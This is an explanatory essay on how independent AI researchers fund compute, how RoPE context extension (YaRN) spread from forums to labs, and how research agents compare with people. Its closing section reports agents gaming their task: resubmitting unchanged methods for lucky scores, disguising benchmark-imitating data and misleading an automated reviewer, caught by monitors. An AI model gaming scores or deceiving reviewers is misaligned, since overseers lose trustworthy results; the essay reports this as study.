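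## What compute sponsors give and what they ask in return

Ng bought his own machine, and NDIF's users share one funded by American taxpayers. Theia Vogel's introspection work ran on data-centre GPUs, and Prime Intellect paid at least part of the bill. The resulting paper, *Latent Introspection*, reports the GPU-hours for the whole project, including unpublished runs, so readers can work out how much a grant for such research has to cover.

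### The price of 600 GPU-hours

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used about 600 GPU-hours on H100 and H200 cards. The main experiments on Qwen 32B and the misalignment tests took about 75 of those hours, the repeat on Llama 3.3 70B took 30, and the one on Qwen2.5 72B took 21. The published results therefore needed about 126 hours. (The paper's own estimate is "roughly 20%" of the total, or 120.)

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price of an hour on an H100 at $2.74 for completed rentals and the median advertised rate at $3.53. The first figure gives more weight to large-volume rentals, so someone renting one or two cards will probably pay closer to the second.

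Three other figures come from the same autumn. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price for late November. Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, calculates a November median from cloud companies' posted prices. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports what the cloud company Nebius charges from October 1.

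| Price of an H100 | Per hour | Published results (126 hours) | Whole project (600 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed rentals (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $345 | $1,644 |
| Implied price (EconoTimes) | $2.95 | $372 | $1,770 |
| Advertised median (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $445 | $2,118 |
| Posted median (Sarı) | $3.92 | $494 | $2,352 |
| Nebius list price (Asianet Newsable) | $4.50 | $567 | $2,700 |

At the advertised median price, the project cost about $2,100. The team doesn't say how many of the hours were on H200s, which cost more. At the late-November price of $6.88 an hour, a project run entirely on H200s would have cost about $4,100. But Vogel ran the first experiment in December 2025, when GPU prices were lower. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts most on-demand H100 prices that month between $2.20 and $3.00 an hour, and at those prices the project would have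 cost $1,300 to $1,800. The $2 rate used for earlier estimates is too low for late 2026.

SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so even researchers with money could not always get a GPU. A sponsor that already holds capacity can therefore offer compute that researchers might not be able to buy.

### What the unpublished hours bought

The other 474 hours went to preliminary experiments, successive versions of the prompts, and runs that the team left out of the paper. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues don't give a breakdown, but the main experiment gives some idea of the scale. It covered 2,160 combinations of concept, prompt and random seed, at about two minutes each. Rerunning all of them takes about 75 hours and costs about $265, so 474 hours is enough time for six reruns.

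A team that rewrites a prompt or adds a concept, as this one did, must repeat at least part of this work. A rented card also costs the same whether it is running or idle while someone looks for a bug, though some of that time is useful, as it was with Vogel's accidental test of a false location.

Unpublished runs also make a paper harder to judge, because researchers can try many versions and report only the one that looks best. The team limited this problem by publishing all 24 prompts, including those that did badly, but readers still can't tell how many others it tried.

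Grant applicants have to budget for more than the final experiments. In this project, a researcher who had requested only the hours needed for those experiments would have run out about a fifth of the way through. One project isn't enough to establish a general ratio, but for exploratory work it seems reasonable to request several times the compute that the final experiments need.

### Who offers what

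Prime Intellect's *Free Compute @ ICLR* advertises "Fast Compute Grants" of $500 to $100,000 in credits. Applicants from any country can email a pitch describing their project, the compute they need and their previous work. The company promises an answer within two weeks. The smallest grant would have covered the published experiments in *Latent Introspection* at $3.53 an hour, with about $55 left over.

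The offer dates from 2024. The same page lists a $50 credit, which expired at the end of that year, for people attending ICLR, a machine learning conference. Prime Intellect was then a new company. Rowe (2024) reported in Fortune that it had raised $5.5 million for a platform that pools surplus computing power from around the world.

It is unclear whether the programme continues. No post listed on Prime Intellect's blog up to June 2026 has a title announcing or renewing it. But the company was still giving compute to researchers well after 2024, supporting both Theia Vogel's December experiment and the later paper. Vogel's home page describes the support for the experiment as a "compute grant" without naming the programme.

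CloudRift's *Build Something Powerful. We'll Cover the GPUs* offers smaller sums, $100 to $1,000 in credits for its gaming and workstation cards, and doesn't require a publication record. Sarı's median price for an RTX 4090, the card Ng used, is $0.48 an hour. At that price, $1,000 buys about 2,080 hours, more than six times the estimated hours for Ng's search for the best layers. It would cover less than half the compute for *Latent Introspection* on H100s.

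Some sponsors give money for open-source software. The investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross founded AI Grant in 2017, and it has paid for work on GGUF, the file format that lets llama.cpp users load repeng's vectors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz runs Open Source AI Grants for independent researchers, hackers and small teams. Its third batch of grantees included Janus, whose argument about information flow Vogel put into the prompt.

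Thinking Machines Lab is an AI company that sells Tinker, a service for training open-weight models. It offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on such models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, August 2026). It also offers research grants starting at $5,000 and, for university classes, $250 per student (*Tinker*).

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, wants researchers to stop renting compute. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* offers money for computing clusters that individuals or communities can own, because renters are exposed to price rises and could lose access. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports Andreessen Horowitz's finding that rents had risen since January 2026 by 35% for the H100 and about 65% for the RTX PRO 6000, one of the cards CloudRift offers. A fixed dollar grant therefore bought about a quarter fewer hours on an H100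 and two fifths fewer on an RTX PRO 6000. But buying makes sense only for someone who keeps the hardware busy, and a researcher who needs 600 hours on a data-centre card would leave it idle for most of its life.

Two other offers have narrower terms. Nosana, which runs a decentralised GPU network, pays in a dollar-linked cryptocurrency, its own token and credits for the network. Together AI's *Research credits program request* describes small grants for students the company invites.

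| Sponsor | Amount | Form | Who can get it | What the sponsor asks | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | $500–$100,000 | GPU credits | anyone | a convincing pitch | 2024, present status unclear |
| CloudRift | $100–$1,000 | GPU credits | anyone with a useful project | a mention on publication | no date |
| AI Grant | $5,000–$50,000 | compute or cash | open-source projects | "no strings attached" | founded 2017, no current deadline |
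| Andreessen Horowitz | not public | grants | independents and small teams | open-source work | third batch, no date |
| Thinking Machines Lab | up to $50,000 | Tinker credits | safety researchers | use of the grantee's name in marketing | August 2026 |
| Foresight Institute | $30,000–$100,000 | money for local hardware | individuals, teams, organisations | open-source results, progress reports | deadline October 31, 2026 |
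| Nosana | $5,000–$50,000 | cryptocurrency and credits | developers, researchers, companies | proof of each milestone | no date |
| Together AI | a few hundred dollars | credits | invited students | an acknowledgement | no date |

The larger grants are generous for work on existing models. Prime Intellect's maximum of $100,000 would pay for about 47 projects the size of *Latent Introspection*. It would also buy about 28,000 hours on an H100, which is a small amount for training a large model. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B took roughly 180,000 hours on older GPUs.

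### Schemes that need an institution

Public programmes give far more computing time, but rarely to individuals. UK Research and Innovation's *AI open access call* (2026) offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer. The maximum is about what Ai2 needed to train Olmo 3 Think 32B. The minimum is 83 times what *Latent Introspection* used in total, so a project of that size would have been too small for the call.

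The project leader needed a contract or a "substantial relationship" with an eligible organisation, and academic projects needed someone at lecturer level or above. Companies had to cover part of the costs. For feasibility studies and industrial research, the donated computing could make up at most 70% of a small firm's project. The call closed on July 17, 2026.

Each applicant reviewed up to five proposals from a pool other than their own, so that their scores couldn't affect their own chances. Proposals then went into three tiers, and the organisers could choose partly at random within the top two, which reduces the advantage of well-known applicants. But the criteria also included earlier use of GPUs and proof that the research needed more of them, which favours people who already have access.

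The US counterpart is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the National Science Foundation launched in January 2024. It too takes applications from researchers at American institutions, so a hobbyist would normally need to partner with one.

Foundations and companies that fund AI safety often do the same in practice. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, gives grants from $12 million that Open Philanthropy provided. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* says it supports independent researchers as well as academics, but considers only people nominated by established experts. The four grants it lists went to researchers at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, all organisations, which were chosen from over 100 proposals and received more than $5 million in total. The fund's backers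 include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

People with university posts can get a large amount of compute by applying for grants. A PhD student's blog post, Idle Words' *How to apply for and get compute grants (for students)*, reports that the student and some friends won more than 100,000 GPU-hours on A100 cards with two to three weeks of effort. At Sarı's median of $1.94 an hour, that is worth about $194,000. People whose applications all failed are less likely to write such a guide, so this example is weak evidence of how much applicants get on average. But it suggests that universities are short of compute partly because people don't apply for it.

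### Grants that also pay the researcher

The $2,100 for *Latent Introspection* is probably less than a month's pay for any one of its four authors. A compute grant covers the GPU bill, but an independent researcher still has to find money for rent elsewhere.

Prime Intellect's *AI Research Resident* describes a remote programme of 3 to 12 months for researchers, engineers and hackers who want to move into AI research. Anthropic's fellowship combines pay, computing money and mentoring from its staff. These programmes suit people who can take months away from other work, whereas $500 of credits is useful even to someone who has only an evening free.

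Fellows also work more closely with the sponsor, which affects what they study. For example, two Anthropic Fellows built a public circuit-tracing tool that is useful to outsiders, but it extended a research programme Anthropic had already chosen.

### What sponsors get out of it

Publicity is the least demanding thing a sponsor can ask for. CloudRift wants a mention, and Together AI asks students for an acknowledgement. Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* goes further and requires grantees to let the company use their names and details of their participation in its marketing, without paying or telling them. Foresight also publicises the projects it funds, but lets grantees ask for privacy.

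Donating compute is very cheap advertising for a company the size of Prime Intellect. In 2026 it announced a $130 million funding round and said its annualised revenue had passed $100 million. At that rate, all the compute for *Latent Introspection*, even at full market price, would cost about 11 minutes of revenue. In return, the company's name appeared in a blog post that researchers argued about for months and in the paper that followed.

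Sponsors also learn about their products and get useful work done. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Our Open-Source Environments Program* (2025) offers bounties of $100 to more than $5,000 for reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring that developers use to train and test models. The bounties and a residency had together produced more than 400 environments in two months. Prime Intellect says it was already using community environments to train and evaluate its own model, INTELLECT-3. This arrangement is closer to paid piecework than to a gift, although the environments are open source, so others can use them too.

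The same programme is also a way to find staff. More than 500 people applied for the residency, and a company that has watched someone work for several months knows more about them than it could learn from an interview. Vogel's case doesn't fit this motive, though, because Vogel later joined an academic group in Prague.

Some sponsors also have political or moral aims. Prime Intellect says it wants to build "open superintelligence", and Foresight argues that people will need their own computing to have a say in the future. Such beliefs are hard to separate from business interests. Prime Intellect sells tools for training models that customers own, so it would gain customers if its view of open AI prevailed. FAR.AI has less to sell, and its stated purpose is to reduce the risks of AI.

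### How sponsorship can steer research

Credits that work on only one platform have the most direct influence on what research a recipient can do. CloudRift and Prime Intellect offer ordinary GPUs, on which a researcher can attach hooks, train an autoencoder or run anything else that fits in memory. Tinker credits pay for training models. They would have been of little use to Vogel, who trained nothing and needed to edit activations partway through a conversation.

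The topics Thinking Machines Lab suggests reflect what Tinker does. They include training a model to defend computer systems without making it better at attacking them, safeguards that survive further training, and the conditions under which narrow fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour. None is mainly about reading activations. The company says the list is deliberately incomplete, but $50,000 in Tinker credits gives a researcher who is open to different topics a good reason to choose a question about fine-tuning. Similarly, Prime Intellect offers to pay for evaluating academic benchmarks if their creators build them with the *verifiers* library and publish them on the company's hub.

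Sponsors can also offer cash for research on topics they prefer. In June 2026 Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* offered $100,000 plus $25,000 in credits for research on AI that people can work with in real time. The company had recently published its own work on the subject, which it said the field had neglected. Such a grant is intended to move people into an area quickly, and can do so.

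Prime Intellect, by contrast, paid for Vogel's experiment even though none of the ten projects suggested in its 2024 call was about introspection or interpretability. Nine concerned building or training models, and one concerned alignment. So a list of topics doesn't necessarily exclude other work. But rejected applications aren't made public, and one success doesn't show how many people with similar ideas were turned down or never applied.

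Expiry dates favour short projects. OpenAI gives researchers API credits that lapse after a year, with no extension, and it reviews applications only once a quarter. No project described earlier is known to have ended because its credits expired, but it could happen. Ng found his best layers in 2024 and didn't publish the full account or the second search until 2026, so a 12-month credit would have run out in between.

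Losing a sponsor's support disrupts research more when the model is closed. OpenAI's grantees must follow its usage policies, and the company can warn users or restrict their access. If it restricts access or the credits run out, the researcher can't repeat the experiment without paying OpenAI. Someone studying an open-weight model can move the same weights and code to another provider.

Sponsors openly select by reputation, so this is the best-documented of these influences. FAR.AI requires a nomination, Together AI requires an invitation, and Foresight gives priority to teams with "proven expertise". CloudRift and Prime Intellect have lower barriers but still look at past work. Vogel had already written repeng, and the published record doesn't show whether an unknown applicant with the same idea would have received the same support. Selecting this way probably directs support to people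 who could already do some research without it.

A more serious concern is that a sponsor may have a stake in the result. Prime Intellect had nothing obvious to gain or lose from whether Qwen detects a vector in its cache. But Thinking Machines Lab had just released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, when it offered money for estimating the worst harm that open-weight models could cause. A high estimate would be awkward for it. The laboratories behind the AI Safety Fund likewise pay for evaluations of the kind of model they sell. To their credit, these sponsors fund such questions at all, and nothing in the grant announcements suggests that they changed a finding. Readers should still know who funded the work, and give such a result more weight once someone without a grant from the same sponsor has replicated it.

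### The case for attaching conditions

Sponsors have ordinary reasons for many of these terms. Credits for spare capacity cost a cloud company less than the same amount in cash, and with an expiry date, the company knows when it can stop reserving that capacity. Credits for a particular service are harder to spend on something unrelated to research. FAR.AI says it requires nominations because it has too few people to evaluate proposals, and that it plans public calls.

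Foresight gives money rather than credits for its own products, but it asks for an itemised budget, tax documents and progress reports, and it takes about three months to review an application. CloudRift, a commercial sponsor, decides within two weeks and asks for one sentence of thanks. Its offer may well interfere less with a short project by one person.

Vogel's December experiment was far too small for a national supercomputer, but a GPU company's support was enough to produce a public result that others could check and dispute.

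## What independent work adds to laboratory research and what it lacks

Large laboratories sometimes build the work of independent researchers into their own models. In mid-2023, hobbyists on the Reddit forum LocalLLaMA found a method that took little computation and let language models handle texts several times longer than those they were trained on. Models from Meta and Alibaba soon used closely related methods, and a major conference accepted the hobbyists' own paper after review.

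### How to stretch a model's context

A model's context length is the number of tokens it can process at once. For Meta's first LLaMA models it was 2,048, and the limit comes from the way they track position. Attention compares a vector from the current token, called the query, with the keys of earlier tokens. On its own, that comparison ignores word order. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) add the order by splitting each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotating every pair in proportion to the token's position. For each token, pair i turns by the angle

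θᵢ = b^(−2i/d)

Here d is the length of the vector (128 in LLaMA 7B), i runs from 0 to 63, and b is the base, normally 10,000. The first pair turns by one radian, or about 57 degrees, per token and completes a full rotation about every six tokens. The last pair takes about 54,400 tokens to do the same. When the model compares a query at position m with a key at position n, only the distance m − n affects the result.

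Beyond 2,048 tokens, the slow pairs reach angles that never occurred in training, and the model's predictions break down. A blogger called kaiokendev and a team at Meta separately proposed dividing every position by s, the factor by which the context grows. With s = 4, token 8,192 gets the angles that token 2,048 had before. But in the fastest pair, neighbouring tokens differ by 14 degrees instead of 57, which makes it harder for the model to tell the order of nearby words.

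A Reddit user called bloc97 suggested changing the base instead. The aim was to leave the fastest pair alone and slow the slowest one by the full factor s. Pair 0 has an exponent of zero, so it turns at the same speed whatever the base. For the slowest pair, the new base b′ must satisfy

b′^((d−2)/d) = s · b^((d−2)/d)

which gives

b′ = b · s^(d/(d−2))

For s = 4 and d = 128, the last factor is 4^(128/126), or about 4.09, so the base rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. For a doubled context (s = 2), the base would be about 20,200.

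The table shows how many tokens a full turn takes under each method when s = 4. The last column is for a later correction that the same group published as a change to its code.

| Pair | Original | Positions divided by 4 | Base changed | "By parts" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 63 | 251 | 89 | 63 |
| 32 | 628 | 2,513 | 1,271 | 2,062 |
| 48 | 6,283 | 25,133 | 18,067 | 25,133 |
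| 63 | 54,400 | 217,600 | 217,600 | 217,600 |

The correction was necessary because the new base worked well only on models without further training. After fine-tuning on long texts, it did worse than dividing the positions, as EleutherAI explains in a post on the method. The reason is that the new base still produces some angles the model did not see in training. Pair 48, for example, originally took 6,283 tokens to make a full turn, so it covered at most 33% of a turn in the 2,048 tokens used in training. With the new base, it covers 45% of a turn by token 8,192.

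The "by parts" method adjusts each pair according to how many turns it makes within the original context. It leaves pairs that make more than 32 turns unchanged, slows those that make less than one by the full factor s, and blends the two treatments for the rest.

In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) used this method and also multiplied the attention scores by (0.1 · ln s + 1)², which is about 1.3 for s = 4 and makes attention slightly more selective. They found the formula by trial on LLaMA models of several sizes, but EleutherAI's post reports that Mistral 7B needed 0.07 instead of 0.1.

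Bowen Peng is bloc97, and Jeffrey Quesnelle posts as emozilla. Quesnelle had proposed another variant on Reddit, which raises s only as a text outgrows the original context, so short texts are unaffected. Changing s also changes the rotation of every earlier token, so the software has to store keys in the KV cache before rotating them instead of after.

### What the method cost and who used it

Peng and Quesnelle worked at Nous Research, a developer of open models. One co-author was at EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, and the fourth listed no affiliation. The four extended Llama 2 7B's context window from 4,096 tokens to about 131,000 using 384 GPU-hours on A100s, which would cost about $770 at $2 an hour. They list 6,400 GPU-hours for the same step in Code Llama, Meta's programming model, and 64,000 for another long-context model from Meta. Meta's teams trained on much more text,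 so the figures aren't directly comparable.

When the context was only doubled, YaRN's advantage was mostly that it needed less training. The first version of *YaRN* compares perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, on texts of 8,192 tokens. Perplexity was 3.34 with divided positions, 3.35 with YaRN and 3.59 with the changed base. YaRN needed 400 million training tokens, compared with a billion for each of the other two methods.

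In the YaRN paper's own results, models extended with the method scored lower on MMLU, a test where guessing gets 25%, although the paper concludes that YaRN has "no downsides". LLaMA 7B fell from 35.7% to 30.0% when the team extended its context window from 2,048 to about 32,000 tokens, and Llama 2 13B fell from 55.8% to 51.9% at the longest setting. The team suggests that the fine-tuning text, a collection of old books, may explain some of the change. When the team extended LLaMA 7B by dividing the positions instead, it scored even lower, at 25.9%.

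Meta's Code Llama, released shortly before the paper by Peng and colleagues, uses a base of one million. Peng and colleagues consider this an application of their method. They calculate that this base corresponds to a context about 89 times as long as the original, although the model works only up to about 100,000 tokens, or 25 times the original. Meta called the technique "adjusted base frequency", so it is unclear whether its researchers took the idea from Reddit or found it themselves. Alibaba used Quesnelle's variant in Qwen 7B.

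OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, use YaRN to handle texts of up to about 131,000 tokens, and Alibaba recommends it for running its 2025 Qwen3 models on long texts.

The non-profit LAION donated the compute for the Mistral version, according to Nous Research's *Yarn Mistral 7b 128k*, and the team trained it on JUWELS, a publicly funded supercomputer in Germany. Peng and colleagues were short of compute for the Llama 2 version with the longest context, so they continued training from a finished version with a shorter context.

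This problem suited outsiders because Meta had already paid to train the model, and anyone with a gaming graphics card could change one number in the code and measure the result within minutes.

### How far behind are open models?

Ideas about position encoding carry over from open models to closed ones because their architectures are similar, but findings about what a model can do carry over less easily.

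Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

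Other measurements give a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities, measured in October 2026, and about 7 months for a visual test about assembling furniture. A longer lag in cyber skills has a benefit, because people can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public.

*How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It finds that public benchmarks understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two, so a lag measured at four months would really be seven or eight. The post adds that the larger figure may be too high, because people with private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, objects that standard tests use very simple set-ups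 instead of the coding tools that developers train their models to work with. None of these comparisons therefore fully reflects how people use the models.

But independent researchers rarely study the best open model. Vogel's introspection experiment of December 2025 used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, released in November 2024, and Louapre's Eiffel Tower Llama used a model about sixteen months old. The index gives a rough measure of this lag. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scores 129, and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scores 154. If Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was no better than that version of GPT-4o, it was at least 25 points behind the best closed models, three times the gap Epoch measured for the best open models.

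Hardware only partly explains why independent researchers use weak models. NDIF's survey of published papers found a similar preference among academics, and even Anthropic used Gemma 2 2B, then two years old, for part of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). Experiments run faster on small models, and older models often have better tools. Ng's second search, on a Qwen3.5 model about a month after its release, shows that an individual can keep up with new releases when the method needs no ready-made tools.

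A model's age matters most for abilities that appear only in stronger models. If an old 32-billion-parameter model fails to name an injected concept, that is little evidence of what Claude can do now. A result about how training works, such as Pythia's on memorisation, should stay relevant for longer, though someone would still have to check it on a newer model.

### What remains inside the laboratory

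Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment that no outsider could run. They took an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been through some initial training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. They had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, write training data to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

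The winning training set had only about 2,400 examples, which suggests that alignment training might need little data. To test this, outsiders would need the checkpoint from before this training. They would also need to know what the model had already been trained on, because its earlier training included some data about alignment. With only the finished Opus 4.8, even as an open-weight release, they couldn't separate the effect of the 2,400 examples from that of the earlier training.

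Outsiders can attempt something similar with the fully open Olmo 3, which would test the general idea but not Anthropic's particular result.

### What four GPUs can do

The newest survey of university hardware cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) dates from April 2024 and is reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The most common cards were the RTX 3090 (24 GB of memory, about $1,300 at the time), the A6000 (48 GB, about $4,800) and the A100 (80 GB, about $19,000).

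The survey covered academics, not independent researchers. It ran for three weeks, and the organisers recruited people by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. People with too little hardware may have been keener to answer. The survey is also more than two years old, so it can't show what hardware researchers have now.

Still, it is useful to see how long four GPUs would take for some of the projects described so far, ignoring the differences between cards:

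| Project | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Extending Llama 2 7B with YaRN | 384 | 4 days |
| *Latent Introspection*, whole project | 600 | 6 days |
| Extending Code Llama | 6,400 | 67 days |
| Training Olmo 3 Think 32B | 1.4 million | 40 years |

On these figures, an independent researcher with a modest grant can run the same kinds of experiment as a typical academic in the survey. Neither could come close to training a large model. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI found none from academia that year.

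More hardware doesn't guarantee more influential work, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which examined 13,921 papers on language processing. The evidence is incomplete, because only 49.6% of the papers named a GPU model and only 38.5% also gave the number of GPUs. The main analyses of computing capacity use those 38.5%, which may differ from the papers that didn't report their hardware. A paper's influence is also a poor guide to whether its results are correct.

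### Time costs more than computing

For many of these projects, the researchers' time costs more than the computing. Chen and colleagues paid experienced safety researchers $150 an hour. At that rate, the roughly $2,100 spent on computing for *Latent Introspection* would pay for 14 hours of work, but four people spent months on the project.

Independent researchers mostly don't get paid for the months of work that laboratories pay their staff to do. Vogel worked between jobs, Ng took almost two years to publish his account, and EleutherAI lost volunteers to paid work while donors were still giving it GPUs.

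Unpaid researchers also tend to stop once they have an interesting result. Testing a second model, building a larger test set and making a proper comparison take longer than the first experiment and are less fun. Several of the earlier cases lacked controls that would have needed only a few more GPU-hours, so a shortage of time is a better explanation than a shortage of hardware.

### Who checks the results

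YaRN began as a Reddit post and became a poster at ICLR 2024. The evidence improved along the way. The first version of the paper compared models that different teams had trained on different amounts of text. A later version trained the same LLaMA model with all four methods for the same number of steps. It also repeated a test of finding a five-digit number in a long text 50 times at each length instead of 10. Reviewers often ask for such changes, though it isn't clear whether they did here.

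Informal review can be faster than formal review. Commenters raised the noise objection to Vogel's experiment soon after the summary appeared, and the later paper dropped one of its claims after more tests. This worked because the code was public and the topic had attracted people who knew how to run it. A forum post on a less popular subject may get no such attention, whereas a conference has to find reviewers for every paper it considers.

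The cases in earlier sections can't show how often forum research replicates. People retested those findings because they had already attracted interest, and a replication rate would also have to include posts that nobody tried to reproduce.

Independent researchers also test whether effects reported by laboratories occur in other models. Louapre's version of Golden Gate Claude came eighteen months after the original, while Vogel tried concept injection on an open model within two months of Anthropic's paper. Two cases are too few to show that such attempts are getting faster, and Vogel had an easier start, having already written repeng. These attempts can't establish whether a laboratory measured its own model correctly.

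Laboratory papers, like independent ones, don't always go through formal review before people rely on them. Chen and colleagues released theirs as a preprint, but they thanked ten people for feedback, several of them well-known safety researchers. Vogel thanked four informal reviewers. An independent researcher without such contacts may not hear about an obvious problem until after publishing.

### Research agents at $4 an hour

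AI agents now offer a cheaper alternative to much of this work. Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could do the research by having Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, one at a time. Five agents worked in parallel on each kind for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, wrote a short paper describing a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 card, and posted the score for the other four to use.

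Each type of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks. The score on each one was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1, which gives 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, and kept one safety benchmark hidden to check whether the improvement generalised. On that benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten types of misbehaviour.

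For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven types the people had worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was far from even. The human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. For three of the seven types, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the ability check, so the agents had little to beat. An experienced researcher given the same GPU and 150 attempts might do much better, though it would take weeks.

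In a more surprising comparison, 30 runs started from a human idea and 30 others chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. If this result holds up, a researcher who has a good idea for a training method but no time to test it has less to offer than before.

### Do cheap agents help individuals?

One person could cover the costs. An agent used about $4 an hour in API fees, so running five for 48 hours would cost $960. Five H200 cards for the same time would add about $1,650 at the late-2026 price given earlier, for a total of about $2,600, a little more than the computing for *Latent Introspection* cost. The code and benchmarks are public, and the models are small. An individual short of time could benefit more from the agents than a laboratory that already employs people to run experiments.

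But laboratories can spend much more. The team also ran 12 agents for a week on each of two larger models, which would cost about $8,000 per model in API fees, not counting GPUs. More agents may also work better together. When the team stopped five agents from reading one another's results, their score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although the team ran each setup only once. Anthropic can also use its newest models before anyone else, including on checkpoints it never releases.

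Whether agents can take over a piece of research depends on whether a test for it already exists. Ng's search for the best layers and Louapre's search for a steering strength both had a score to maximise, so an agent could probably have done much of that work. The introspection dispute, by contrast, advanced mainly when people noticed that an existing test could give the right answer for the wrong reason and thought of a better one. Chen and colleagues chose the benchmarks for their agents and limit their conclusions to problems that such benchmarks can measure.

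*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the stronger argument that agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. The risk is greatest for what the paper calls "fuzzy tasks", where no simple test shows whether the answer is right. Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason for choosing measurable problems, and they thank the paper's first author, Aleksandr Bowkis, for feedback.

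The agents needed supervision even on problems where progress could be measured. The team found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, agents disguised training data that imitated a benchmark, or misled the automated reviewer. The team caught these cases with a monitor that reviewed the full record after each run. Separate monitors read the code beforehand, but only to decide whether a method could go ahead.

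An individual who gives an agent Ng's 32 questions and asks for the best score would have none of these protections by default. The agent could try thousands of variants and return one that scored well by luck, with a well-written explanation. The easiest defence is a hidden second test, such as Ng's leaderboard submission. It takes little computing, but someone has to plan it before the search begins.

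Whether agents will narrow or widen the gap is still unknown, because Chen and colleagues compared agents with people, not independents with laboratories. At first, both groups will probably produce more results. Laboratories can pay staff to check theirs, while independents will depend even more on strangers willing to rerun their code.
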